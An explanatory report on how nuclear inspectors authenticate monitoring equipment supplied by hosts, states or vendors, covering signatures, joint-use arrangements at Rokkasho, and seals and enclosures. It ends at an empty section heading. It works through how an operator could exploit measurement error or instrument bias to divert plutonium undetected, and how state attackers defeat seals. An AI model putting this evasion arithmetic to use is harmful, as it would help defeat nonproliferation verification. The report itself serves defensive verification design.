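# Authenticating monitoring equipment supplied by states or commercial vendors

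## Who supplies the instruments, and what can go wrong

Authenticating equipment means establishing that a monitoring device is what its supplier says it is, that it works to its specification and that nobody has altered it. This is necessary wherever the parties to an agreement will not take one another's word. An inspectorate (the body that verifies compliance) places instruments on the premises of a host (the state or plant operator under inspection), but it seldom makes all of them itself. Some belong to the host, and others come from other governments or from companies subject to a government's laws. A supplier is anyone who designs, makes or provides the equipment or the data, and may want a particular result from the inspection.

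The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with this problem since its first field inspection in 1962. Its safeguards are checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. Safeguards agreements were in force with 191 states by 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors mainly check the operator's records by counting items such as fuel assemblies and measuring some of them, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). Cameras and seals cover the time between visits, so that inspectors need not measure everything again. The IAEA had 1,133 video cameras in place in 2009. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*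 (2026).

The IAEA uses all this to draw a safeguards conclusion for each state, which it reviews every year. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists the inputs: the state's declarations, the IAEA's own inspections and analysis, and other information such as open sources. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about the material that the state had declared.

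Sometimes the IAEA can draw no conclusion at all. It estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. A year later, in a report to the Board of Governors, the Director General could not give the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). A Board resolution with the same title (IAEA, 2026) noted that for 2025 the agency could reach no conclusion about the material Iran had previously declared, which leaves open whether Iran diverted the uranium. As of November 2026, Iran had still not given inspectors access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

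An instrument that the inspectorate cannot trust hinders verification much as denied access does. According to the IAEA glossary, if someone compromises a component critical to a device's security, the agency can no longer authenticate the device's output or use the device for independent measurements to support a conclusion.

### Three routes of supply

The host is often the most convenient supplier. At a highly automated plant, the useful measuring points lie inside the process line, and the equipment that reaches them is expensive. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), by Tolk of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Zendel of the IAEA, argues that sharing such equipment becomes the only viable way for the IAEA to work effectively at reasonable cost. Safeguards agreements also favor sharing, since they oblige the IAEA to make full use of the state's own accounting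 system and avoid needless duplication. But the host then knows exactly how the instrument performs and may see its data. The IAEA therefore accepts shared equipment only under a formal joint-use arrangement, and Tolk and Zendel hold that it must view its partner as a potential adversary unless the Director General orders otherwise.

Other states supply equipment through the IAEA's voluntary Member State Support Programmes. The agency sets out what it needs, a government pays for or carries out the design work, and the agency tests the result. Qualified laboratories in member states also analyse nuclear and environmental samples for the IAEA, so part of the evidence comes from instruments that it neither owns nor operates. Contributing states can be rivals; the IAEA lists both Russia and the United States among those whose experts helped it estimate how quickly a country could complete each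 route to weapons material.

The third route is through companies. Satellite imagery is the clearest example. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua. In February 2026, such images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA, which had no camera of its own there, cited the traffic in asking for access. A vendor's government may have the legal power to restrict what the company collects or sells, known as shutter control. Under a possible agreement on artificial intelligence, a company's product could be both the instrument and the thing being inspected, because an AI chip can sign a statement about the software it is running, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker.

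In practice, a single instrument may combine several supply routes. A camera may contain a commercial sensor, run software that a support programme paid for, and draw its power and network connection from the host. Each of these suppliers could interfere with a different part.

### Four failures and one camera

Suppose a company in one country makes a camera, and an inspectorate installs it above a pond of spent reactor fuel in another. The obvious worry is a false reading that favours the host. For example, the operator might remove fuel and send the inspectorate last month's pictures of a full pond. To prevent this, the inspectorate puts the camera in a tamper-indicating enclosure, which shows whether anyone has opened or pierced it, and sets the camera to add a cryptographic signature to each image. Old or edited pictures will then fail the signature check. The operator can still dim the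 lights or replace the real fuel assemblies with dummies.

The danger could also come from the manufacturer, or from the government that can give it orders. Hidden software could drop certain frames or insert a movement that never took place, producing a false reading in the supplier's favour. A supplier's government might do this to shield an ally or fabricate a case against a rival, and a company might do it to hide a defect and keep a contract. The enclosure doesn't prevent this because nobody opens it, and the cryptographic mark doesn't either because the camera applies it to whatever image its software produces.

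A small bias in a measuring instrument can be enough to hide a diversion of nuclear material. According to the IAEA manual, non-destructive measurements of such material are accurate to within a few per cent, and honest errors of that size are routine. At a plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, an instrument that consistently read 1 per cent low would conceal the removal of 10 kg, more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the bias, because a systematic error stays the same from one reading to the next. Inspectors find it by testing the instrument on a standard of known content, or by sending samples for laboratory analysis, where errors are typically below 1 per cent. Both checks are reliable only if the standard and the laboratory do not depend on the instrument's supplier.

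The camera might also send the inspectorate accurate images and still do harm, if it sends a second copy to the manufacturer's government or carries an undeclared microphone. Tests of accuracy will not reveal this hidden collection. Finding it requires examining the hardware and software for functions that should not be there, and monitoring what the device transmits by cable or radio. Hidden collection primarily harms the host, but it also harms the inspectorate, because a host that believes the inspectors' equipment is spying on it has a reason to expel them. American newspapers reported in 1999 that United States intelligence had used United Nations monitoring equipment in Iraq for this kind of hidden collection.

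Inspectors can also lose the use of equipment if the vendor stops selling spare parts, lets a software licence lapse or comes under an export ban, and authentication can't prevent this. Hosts can cut off service too. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* recounts that Iran has kept the IAEA's recordings from inspectors since February 2021 and told the agency to take cameras down in June 2022. Tehran offered to hand over the recordings if the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force. For a host with something to hide, cutting off service can serve the same purpose as forging data, with less technical risk. But the inspectorate knows a recording is missing on the day it fails to arrive, whereas it may never detect a good forgery. The IAEA counts both evidence of tampering and the inability to meet a safeguards objective as possible anomalies, whatever the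 reason for them.

### Authenticating the device, authenticating the data, certifying for the host

Equipment authentication checks whether a camera or other instrument is the one the inspectorate approved, with the approved software and nothing added. Tolk and Zendel define data authentication as a cryptographic process that gives assurance that data came from the designated sensor, within the right window of time, and that nobody has modified them since. Either can hold without the other. If a sound camera sends pictures over an unprotected cable, someone could substitute other pictures along the way. Correctly authenticated pictures can also come from a camera that was tampered with before it left the factory.

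Certification is the host's own check that a device is safe to admit to a sensitive building, meaning that it will not start a fire, upset the process or reveal secrets. It and the inspectorate's check, authentication, interfere with each other. If the host opens a camera to look for a transmitter, it could have altered the camera, so the inspectorate will want to examine it again. If the inspectorate takes the camera away to do so, it could have added a transmitter.

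### A signed reading

Data authentication matters most for unattended equipment, because its readings travel to Vienna over lines that the IAEA does not control. For example, a neutron counter may stand beside a plutonium canister. Plutonium emits neutrons in bursts, and the counter registers those that arrive close together in time. The rate of these coincidences rises with the amount of plutonium, and technicians calibrate the counter beforehand using standards of known plutonium content. The counter might produce this record: counter 17, 4 May 2026, 10:00:00, record number 5112, 200 coincidences per second.

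The counter first computes a hash of the record. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. But a hash alone proves little about where a record came from, because anyone can compute one. A host who changed 200 to 150 could attach a new hash to the altered record.

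This is why the counter signs the hash. It holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device, and the inspectorate holds the matching public key, which need not be secret. Only the private key can make a signature that passes the test with the public key, and knowing the public key does not help anyone work out the private one. A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows the arithmetic. The public key consists of 3233 (61 × 53) and 17, and the private key is 2753. The hash, shrunk to fit the example, is 2790.

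- To sign, the counter raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, which is 65. That is the signature, and it travels with the record.
- To check, the receiver raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, which is 2790. It then hashes the record that arrived and compares the two numbers.

If someone changes the record in transit, its hash will no longer be 2790. Real keys are hundreds of digits long because anyone who could split the large number into its two factors could calculate the private key.

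The receiver also has to know that this public key belongs to counter 17. A certificate is a short file that contains the device's name and public key, signed by someone who vouches that the two belong together. That signer's key may need a certificate in turn, which creates a chain. Here the factory signs the counter's certificate with its own key, and the manufacturer signs the factory's certificate with its root key. No higher key certifies the root key, so the inspectorate must obtain its public half by some route it already trusts. Whoever controls the root key's private half can create a valid certificate for a second, false counter 17.

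When the record arrives, the inspectorate's software follows the certificate chain up to the root, confirms that each certificate is still valid, and verifies the signature on the record. It also checks the time and the record number, because otherwise someone could send yesterday's record again today with its valid signature.

Suppose that everything passes. The inspectorate now knows that something holding counter 17's private key signed this record and that nobody has changed it since. What it wanted to know was how much plutonium is in the canister. Write *R* for the rate the counter registers, *m* for the kilograms of plutonium present, *k* for the calibration factor and *s* for coincidences from any other source. In simplified form,

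*R* = *km* + *s*.

If *k* is 100 and *s* is zero, a rate of 200 means 2 kg. But if the host removes 1 kg and hides a neutron source beside the counter, adding 100 coincidences per second, the rate is still 100 × 1 + 100 = 200, and the inspectorate still calculates 2 kg. Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary who can bring in radiation sources or shielding to influence a measurement. Shielding makes material seem to be missing, which could help a host understate what leaves a plant. In both cases the measurement is false even though the message is genuine and the counter works properly.

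A dishonest supplier could falsify the readings by installing software that adds 100 to the count before it is signed. It could also have kept a copy of the private key at the factory, which would let it produce signed records without the counter. A valid signature is also no evidence that the counter will keep working, or that it isn't sending a copy of its readings somewhere else.

Tolk and Zendel report that people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment. They write that without adequate authentication and tamper indication, the only valid answer is "I don't know". An inspectorate therefore has to work out, before it relies on an instrument, who could make the instrument produce misleading data and how inspectors would find out.

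## The agreement under which the IAEA accepts shared equipment

The rules on sharing equipment start from two paragraphs of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), the IAEA's model text for safeguards agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to use the state's accounting system instead of duplicating it, and paragraph 7 requires the agency's verification to include independent measurements. Using an operator's instrument helps the IAEA comply with paragraph 31, but the measurement is not independent if the operator can influence the reading. A joint-use arrangement sets the terms on which the IAEA will accept readings from an operator's instrument as its own evidence.

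Inspectors had no such terms when they first went to a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, in 1969. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) recount in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that the inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff take measurements and wrote down "independent" readings from the operator's own instruments. This guarded against copying errors, but a rigged instrument would have misled the inspectors too.

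### The case for sharing and the case against

The main reasons for sharing equipment are its price and the automation of production lines, and both matter more once a plant has been built. The IAEA had little or no say in the early design of Tokai, an older Japanese reprocessing plant. Ehinger and Johnson write that running new data lines through a finished plant is nearly impossible, and that adding an acceptable unattended sampling system at Tokai would have been too intrusive and expensive. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) reports that the IAEA's workload is growing faster than its budget. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency also pays for any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request. Sharing also reduces radiation exposure, because inspectors and technicians spend less time near radioactive material, and it leaves operators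 with less equipment to work around.

Tolk and Zendel also list five drawbacks of sharing equipment. Outsiders may doubt that the IAEA's conclusions are independent, and the agency may struggle to establish that the data are genuine. A partner who knows exactly how an instrument performs can plan how to evade it. For example, an operator who knows the smallest amount of plutonium a doorway detector can register could carry out slightly less each time. A partner who sees the data can adjust its declarations to match. Finally, authentication may cost so much that sharing the instrument saves no money. Finch and colleagues add that operators worry that some of the data may be commercially sensitive.

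Finch and colleagues looked for a kind of plant where these drawbacks would be small, and proposed encapsulation plants, which load spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial. The operator's cranes and transporters could record the weight and route of every fuel assembly and canister, and this information is unlikely to be secret. The IAEA could use it to check that each load went where the operator said it did, which matters because nobody will be able to verify the fuel again after burial. But the data cannot distinguish a fuel assembly from a steel dummy of the same weight, so they would mainly help inspectors keep track of fuel they had already measured by other means.

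### What the partners agree to

If an operator plans to buy neutron counters for its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which a plant processes plutonium powder, and the IAEA wants to use the readings too, the agency should become involved while the counters are still being designed. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, a non-binding 2019 guide for designers, gives the same advice. One reason is that the tamper-indicating enclosure has to protect the sensors and cables as well as the electronics, and is hard to fit around equipment already in a production line.

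The shared system also needs its own vulnerability assessment, in which experts look for ways to defeat it. The IAEA carries out a similar assessment before it authorises an instrument for inspections, but Tolk and Zendel require a further one of the system as the partners will use it. A counter that is secure in a laboratory may be less secure in a plant where the operator supplies its power, keeps the radiation sources for calibrating it and runs a cable from it to the control room.

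An innocent mistake at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan shows how much an instrument's surroundings can matter. Before building the tank in which the plant measures newly dissolved fuel, Japanese engineers made an exact copy to study how well it would work. But they discovered only while commissioning the real tank that air bubbles collected under metal sheaths inside it and made the pressure gauges read incorrectly. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, which Ehinger and Johnson say took a lot of time and money.

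The Deputy Director General who heads the Department of Safeguards must approve every joint-use arrangement. Installed counters stay under IAEA seals or seals common to both partners, and the operator may not open them unless IAEA staff are present. The IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch. The arrangement should also settle how the partners will handle calibration and routine maintenance, since anyone able to change the calibration factor can alter every later reading.

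These terms burden the operator. If a counter fails at night, the operator may have to wait for an inspector before anyone can repair it, even if the plant cannot run without it. Rokkasho is far from Vienna, and Ehinger and Johnson recommend keeping spare modules on site and using equipment that transmits enough diagnostic information for technicians at headquarters to guide an inspector through a repair. The operator may also have to wait for the shared equipment's data and may never see some of it.

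Partners often respond by asking the IAEA, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that in many cases the trust these partners want would allow them to alter the equipment or the data. The IAEA's conclusion could then be challenged even if nobody had altered anything. An operator that bears much of the cost and has done nothing wrong has an understandable complaint, but the IAEA cannot relax the rules for honest operators without first knowing which ones are honest. The restrictions can also protect an honest operator, because if a reading later looks suspicious, the operator can show that it had no opportunity to change the reading.

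### Why the operator declares first

The IAEA's general policy is to avoid sharing data, though almost every joint-use arrangement allows some sharing. Tolk and Zendel hold that the agency should not share a reading until the operator has declared how much material is present. Every measurement contains some error, and an operator who already knew the reading could tailor the declaration to exploit that error.

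Suppose 200 canisters each hold exactly 10 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's counter makes random errors with a standard deviation of 100 g, so about two-thirds of its readings fall between 9.9 and 10.1 kg. The operator knows the true contents from its own, better measurements. If the operator sees a reading of 9.92 kg before declaring the canister's contents, it can declare 9.92 kg and remove 80 g of plutonium that no record covers. If the next canister reads 10.07 kg, the operator declares the true 10 kg and takes nothing.

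About half the canisters will read low. If the errors are normally distributed, those canisters read low by an average of σ√(2/π), or 80 g, where σ is the standard deviation. The operator therefore gains about 80 g from each of 100 canisters, or 8 kg in all, which is roughly enough for a bomb. No single canister looks suspicious, and the declaration matches the reading exactly for every canister from which the operator stole.

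Inspectors can expose the scheme by subtracting each declaration from its reading and adding up the differences. When the declarations are honest, high and low readings largely cancel out, and the total typically strays from zero by √200 × 100 g, or about 1.4 kg. This operator has removed all the negative differences, so the readings exceed the declarations by about 8 kg in total, more than five times that amount. The IAEA has a legal reason to keep such totals, because its model agreement calls for a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy.

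A more careful operator could make the same calculation. Suppose inspectors investigate whenever the readings exceed the declarations by 4.2 kg, which is three times the spread expected when nothing has been removed. An operator who removes 4.2 kg without seeing the readings will trigger an investigation about half the time, because random errors may push the total either way, but one who sees the readings first can stop just below the limit every time.

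Seeing the readings early helps the operator even more if the counter has a constant error. If it reads every canister 100 g low, the operator can declare exactly what it reads and remove 20 kg in total, while the running total of differences between declarations and readings stays at zero. The IAEA manual calls the loss of small amounts over a long time a "bias defect", and inspectors need laboratory analysis to detect it.

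An operator could still obtain the readings even if the inspectorate withholds its files. Tolk and Zendel treat any data that leave an enclosure unencrypted as already shared, because the partner has access to the cable. A digital signature shows who sent a reading but doesn't conceal the reading. Tolk and Zendel also warn that a partner who receives data knows when a device has failed and might exploit the failure, which is a particular problem with seals. If a motion sensor triggers a camera, the system must disguise the signal between them. Otherwise the partner could experiment to find out how much movement the sensor misses.

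The rule on declaring first is of little help when the operator owns the sensor, because the operator needs its signal to run the plant and will see it before the IAEA does. If the operator bases its declaration on that sensor and the IAEA checks the declaration against the same sensor, any sensor error affects both figures, and comparing them will not expose it. The IAEA then needs independent evidence, such as samples its inspectors take at short notice.

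### When the equipment falls short

When shared equipment cannot meet all the requirements, the partners have to agree case by case on additional measures to compensate, according to Tolk and Zendel. Ehinger and Johnson list several that would suit a reprocessing plant. For instance, inspectors can test a detector with a radiation source that they keep under seal, use portable instruments to check a cable for undeclared connections, or compare readings from adjoining tanks.

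If no additional measure can establish that the data are authentic, the IAEA may still use them to check whether other information is consistent. Inspectors did this at a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which operated from 1971 to 1990. They copied data by hand from the operator's paper chart recorders for 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson report that these unauthenticated data helped several times to resolve a discrepancy or confirm a declaration. When liquid moves from one tank to another, the level falls in the first and rises in the second, so to hide a transfer the operator would have had to falsify several charts by hand and keep them consistent.

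Agreement among an operator's digital records is less reassuring than agreement among paper charts was at Karlsruhe, because a single program could alter all of a modern plant's records together. But inspectors still have a reason to investigate if the operator's data conflict with the IAEA's own.

### Sharing with Euratom

In the European Union, the IAEA shares equipment with Euratom, which inspects the same plants under European law. By 2014 the two had surveillance systems in all the larger civil nuclear facilities there, according to *The Security Plan for the joint EURATOM/IAEA Remote Monitoring Network* (Stronkhorst, Levert and colleagues, 2014). Cameras, electronic seals and measuring devices feed data into joint networks that generally have no connection to the operators' computers. A growing number of sites sent the data every day to servers in Luxembourg and Vienna.

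At that time the IAEA was also preparing to replace more than 1,200 surveillance cameras with a new model it had developed with other inspectorates. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (Hadfi, 2014) describes joint-use procedures that allow several inspectorates and states to share the images and review them independently.

Under arrangements of this kind, the IAEA does not have to rely on a sensor that the operator needs for its own work. Some caution is still needed, because Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission and the states that host the plants are members of the European Union. Tolk and Zendel's rule that the IAEA must view its partner as a potential adversary has no exception for regional inspectorates.

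### Sharing with the operator at Rokkasho

The IAEA has found it harder to share equipment with an operator. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) owns the Rokkasho plant, which has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Inspectors there rely on more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. An international forum of experts had recommended joint-use systems, preferably the operator's own, to save money and space. Ehinger and Johnson report that this proved difficult and expensive. Most of the systems originally had few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly.

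Ehinger and Johnson describe 18 systems, not counting the analysis software. The IAEA shares 12 with the Japanese state alone and five with both the state and the operator, and it keeps one for itself. The designers spent most on protecting the most important measurements. On the 12 most important process tanks, inspectors have their own high-accuracy pressure gauges, which measured volume to within 0.05 per cent during commissioning. For another 80 vessels, the IAEA mostly takes a copy of the signal from the operator's ordinary industrial gauges. Its software compares the volume sent from one tank with the volume received by the next, so a false reading from an operator's gauge may conflict with a reading from a protected tank nearby.

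The IAEA also uses the operator's sampling system, in which pneumatic tubes carry small jugs of solution to the laboratory at 20 metres per second. It installed its own light-beam detectors along the tubes to track and time each inspection sample. A jug that somebody diverted or held up would arrive late.

In one case, the IAEA planned to share the operator's system for measuring drums of plutonium waste but abandoned the idea because it could not justify the cost of authentication. Instead, inspectors remeasure randomly chosen drums with a version of the agency's standard gamma-ray spectrometer, which takes about 15 minutes per drum.

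After this experience, Ehinger and Johnson recommended that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent systems wherever possible. They thought it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment from the start. A month earlier, Tolk and Zendel had presented sharing as the only viable solution for such plants. Neither pair published a cost comparison that would settle the matter, but their positions overlap. Ehinger and Johnson accept that lack of space will always make some sharing necessary, and both pairs blame high costs on adding authentication too late. Sharing may well save money if designers include authentication from the start, but Rokkasho can't be used to confirm this because its designers mostly did not.

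Experience at Rokkasho also does not show how shared equipment performs over years of full production. The lessons from 2009 come from installing the systems and commissioning the plant. The plant's owner has repeatedly postponed its completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

### A second attempt next door

The IAEA has nevertheless chosen extensive sharing again for J-MOX, a plant on the same site that will turn Rokkasho's plutonium into reactor fuel. *J-MOX Project*, a paper from about 2024 by Chew, Emmer and colleagues from the IAEA, the Japanese safeguards authority and JNFL, describes plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. Each of the three organisations will own and maintain some of the equipment.

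The IAEA had also started early at Rokkasho, in 1987. But Ehinger and Johnson report that it could not yet state its requirements when it first saw the design, and that the operator's contracts made changes very difficult. For J-MOX, the IAEA set up a project in 2005, five years before construction began, and in 2006 the partners formed a joint committee to apply the lessons of Rokkasho. The committee has to approve the requirements, designs, test plans and test results for shared equipment before work moves to the next stage. Chew and colleagues state that the IAEA must take part in every step, from the first requirements to use and maintenance.

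JNFL will own the neutron counters that measure plutonium left in the plant's glove boxes, but the IAEA still had to work out how to split their signals securely and authenticate the data. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is developing the counters under a contract with JNFL, and the IAEA has asked for American support so that it can work with the laboratory on a method of sharing them. Los Alamos knows the counters best, but it would be helping to secure its own product for two customers with different interests. Ehinger and Johnson's advice that a third party should test every system for vulnerabilities is therefore especially relevant here.

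An early start can also leave the IAEA with old equipment. Construction of J-MOX stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and work on the main building did not restart until September 2022. Chew and colleagues warn that with further delays, stored hardware could deteriorate and software could become outdated, and the IAEA would then have to pay for upgrades or replacements before installation.

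## Sealing and testing the device

A joint-use arrangement forbids the operator to open shared equipment unless IAEA staff are present, but the equipment must still show whether anyone has opened it without them. So must the IAEA's own instruments, which spend months in the host's building between visits. How much protection the equipment needs depends on who might attack it. The IAEA develops and tests equipment on the assumption that the attacker has the resources of a state, which Tolk and Zendel call the "National Level Threat".

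### An attacker with the resources of a state

This attacker knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, so designers can't rely on a hidden switch or an unpublished circuit diagram. The assumption is realistic because, as Johnston and Maerli (2003) point out in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, a host can insist on understanding any monitoring hardware before approving it. Security then depends on keeping the keys secret, so the device has to store them where nobody can read them and erase them if somebody tries.

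The attacker can probably obtain a copy of the device and practise on it. An attacker who ruined dozens of cameras in a laboratory while developing a technique might need only a few minutes with the real one. Each unit needs its own keys and physical fingerprint to limit what the attacker can learn from a copy.

The fingerprint also matters because the attacker can hide a break-in by replacing the damaged enclosure, such as a drilled lid, with an exact counterfeit. A serial number doesn't help much, since anyone who can make the lid can engrave the number. Designers prefer features that arise by chance, such as scratches or a swirl in molded plastic, which even the manufacturer could not reproduce on demand. Inspectors photograph the pattern at the start and compare the device with the photograph later.

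Tolk and Zendel also assume that the attacker has complete access to everything outside the sealed enclosures. An operator could cut an unprotected cable and feed in a false signal, unless the sensor signs the data before sending it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides, explains that the IAEA ran some cables through metal conduit, which inspectors checked by eye, and adds "Need a better method". A long conduit has a large surface to examine, and Tolk and Zendel advise keeping the surface that inspectors must check as small as possible.

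Finally, the attacker has plenty of time at the site. It can watch how the equipment responds to conditions under its control and pick up stray electromagnetic emissions that show when the equipment is taking a measurement. An operator who knew when a camera was about to take a picture could move fuel between pictures, so the device must not reveal its timing. The attacker may also know of operating system flaws that no security software yet addresses, so installing every available patch does not make a device safe.

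Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can muster a million to a billion times more people and money than an individual or small group. The people who do the tampering act on their government's orders and are unlikely to face injury or prison. Inspectors may not find evidence of the tampering until months later.

### Seals

A seal is a device that an intruder has to break or remove to get in. It does not prevent entry, and it reveals entry only if the intruder cannot then restore or replace it. According to the IAEA manual, a sealing system consists of the container, the wire or other fastening, and the seal itself, and inspectors must examine all three. An intact seal does not rule out entry, because an intruder may have cut the wire and rejoined it.

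The IAEA's standard seal since the 1960s has been a copper and brass cup about the size of a coin. Staff in Vienna scratch the inside and melt a little solder onto it, then photograph the random marks. At the plant, an inspector threads a wire through whatever needs closing, secures the ends inside the cup and snaps on the cap. Months or years later an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the materials cost perhaps a dollar, but that the checks kept about two staff busy and were partly subjective. By the time staff found a problem, the inspector had left the plant.

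Inspectors can check other kinds of seal on the spot. The Cobra seal uses a bundle of plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal pushes a blade into the bundle, which cuts some strands at random. Light shone into the fibres then produces a pattern of bright and dark points that the inspector can photograph. For underwater containers, the IAEA uses bolts with metal discs scattered inside, and inspectors can identify each bolt by scanning it with an ultrasonic reader. Removing the bolt breaks a pin inside it but leaves the discs readable, so inspectors can still identify the seal.

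Electronic seals monitor themselves for tampering. The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records when the loop opens and for how long. According to the IAEA manual, there is no known way to splice the 9-micrometre fibre between pulses. Small switches detect the opening of the housing, and a foil of fine wires lines the inside to detect drilling. If either registers an intrusion, the seal erases its keys and can no longer produce a valid message, even if an attacker repairs the housing perfectly. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years powers this response, so removing the main batteries does not prevent it.

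This protection is expensive. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a Cobra seal costs about $100 and electronic seals cost up to a few thousand dollars. Around 2006, the IAEA used about 30,000 passive seals a year and only 2,000 electronic ones, according to Sandia National Laboratories.

### The dispute over American seals

Johnston led a team at Los Alamos that looked for weaknesses in security devices, and Maerli was a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. In 2003 they complained that the IAEA had long adopted American domestic technology with little or no change, citing the metal cup seal and the T-1, an electronic seal that reports by radio. Seals in an American plant help the owner catch a thief or a disloyal employee. Under IAEA safeguards the owner is the suspect, and can draw on the building, the staff and a government's laboratories. Johnston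 and Maerli argued that a seal good enough for domestic use may therefore not be good enough for safeguards. They also questioned the IAEA's practice of leaving its own instruments and calibration standards in the host's plant under such seals.

According to Johnston and Maerli, staff at the American national laboratories replied that the IAEA had adopted the seals only after they had been modified. Johnston and Maerli answered that the changes were "very minor", citing examinations by Johnston's own team. They did not describe the changes, so readers could not judge whether they were minor.

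The laboratories' own material supports the critics on the origin of the metal seal. Sandia's slides describe it as a modification of an Internal Revenue Service (the American tax authority) seal, which the IAEA began using in 1966. The seal's security also came from the random marks and the comparison in Vienna, so its origin doesn't show that it was weak. *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (Johnston, 2001) raises a more worrying problem. It concludes that most seals then in use appeared highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, though better seals, or better use of existing ones, could change this. The complaint about the T-1 seems less important because, according to Sandia's slides, the IAEA had accepted it for one specific facility, a plutonium store in the United States.

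The IAEA has since designed a replacement for the metal seal, called the field verifiable passive seal, which it demonstrated in 2022. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with a unique pattern etched into its parts. An inspector photographs it with a handheld reader when attaching it and again at a later visit, and the reader compares the pictures. The inspector learns of a broken seal while still at the plant and can investigate at once. The reader now also needs protection, because an altered one could accept a counterfeit seal.

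In August 2025 the IAEA reported that the new seal was still gradually replacing the old one. By then, an electronic seal called the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal had also begun to replace the EOSS and was in use at eight facilities in four states. In 2024 the IAEA finished designing a wireless version, which could do the kind of work for which Sandia had offered the T-1.

Johnston and Maerli's complaint about borrowed designs does not apply to the passive seal, because the IAEA developed it for its own inspections. However, the IAEA's announcement includes no results from attempts to attack the seal, so it does not show whether the seal would withstand an attack by a state's laboratory.

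Sandia has developed a seal that "bruises". It contains beads soaked in L-DOPA, a chemical that irreversibly turns brown when damage lets in oxygen. The stain begins to show within about an hour and is obvious within a day, so an inspector does not need to search for a faint scratch. The beads also come in several colours and are arranged at random, which makes the seal difficult to counterfeit. Sandia worked from the IAEA's published requirements, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA is not a customer.

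### Enclosures

A seal on a cabinet door is useless if the operator can drill through the back, so the walls must also reveal tampering. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several ways to build enclosures that do this.

The simplest way to reveal tampering is to use a surface that is hard to repair. Cutting anodised aluminium exposes different-looking metal beneath its outer layer of oxide. Glass and ceramic shatter into pieces that are difficult to put back together, and some coatings glow under ultraviolet light, which makes a patch stand out. The IAEA powder-coats its equipment cabinets for the same reason. These surfaces need no power and cost little. But forklifts and cleaning crews also leave scratches, so a scratch doesn't prove tampering, and an inspector may be unable to see the back or underside of a large cabinet.

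Other enclosures detect a break electrically or optically. Their walls can contain optical fibres or a conductive layer, so that a hole interrupts the light or changes the current. These enclosures can raise an alarm while the inspectors are in another country, but they need power. They must also keep a record that an intruder cannot erase, because otherwise the intruder could make a hole, repair it and reset the alarm.

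A sensor can also monitor the space inside. For example, a light sensor in a dark box responds if someone opens the box in a lit room, but not if the intruder works in the dark. A pressure sensor helps only if a hole would change the pressure. Smartt and Gastelum therefore require either that the intruder be unable to restore the original conditions or that the device make a permanent, authenticated record of the change.

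Containers that belong to the host are harder to protect, because the IAEA may not be allowed to coat or rebuild them. Inspectors can instead measure a container when they first seal it and look for changes later. An eddy-current instrument induces small currents in the metal and detects drilling, plugging or welding because they alter those currents, but it works only on materials that conduct electricity. Laser mapping records the fine shape of the surface, and IAEA inspectors used it in 2024 on casks of spent fuel in Canada. The IAEA has also installed laser curtains in five facilities in four states. These detect anyone entering a storage area, which can save inspectors from sealing every cask separately.

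Sandia's 2013 slides say the container is as important as the seal that closes it, but describe the problem as "still lacking sufficient attention". Two years later, Smartt and Gastelum also found that researchers had worked more on seals than on enclosures. They warned that newly available technology could help people attack both.

### Inside the surveillance camera

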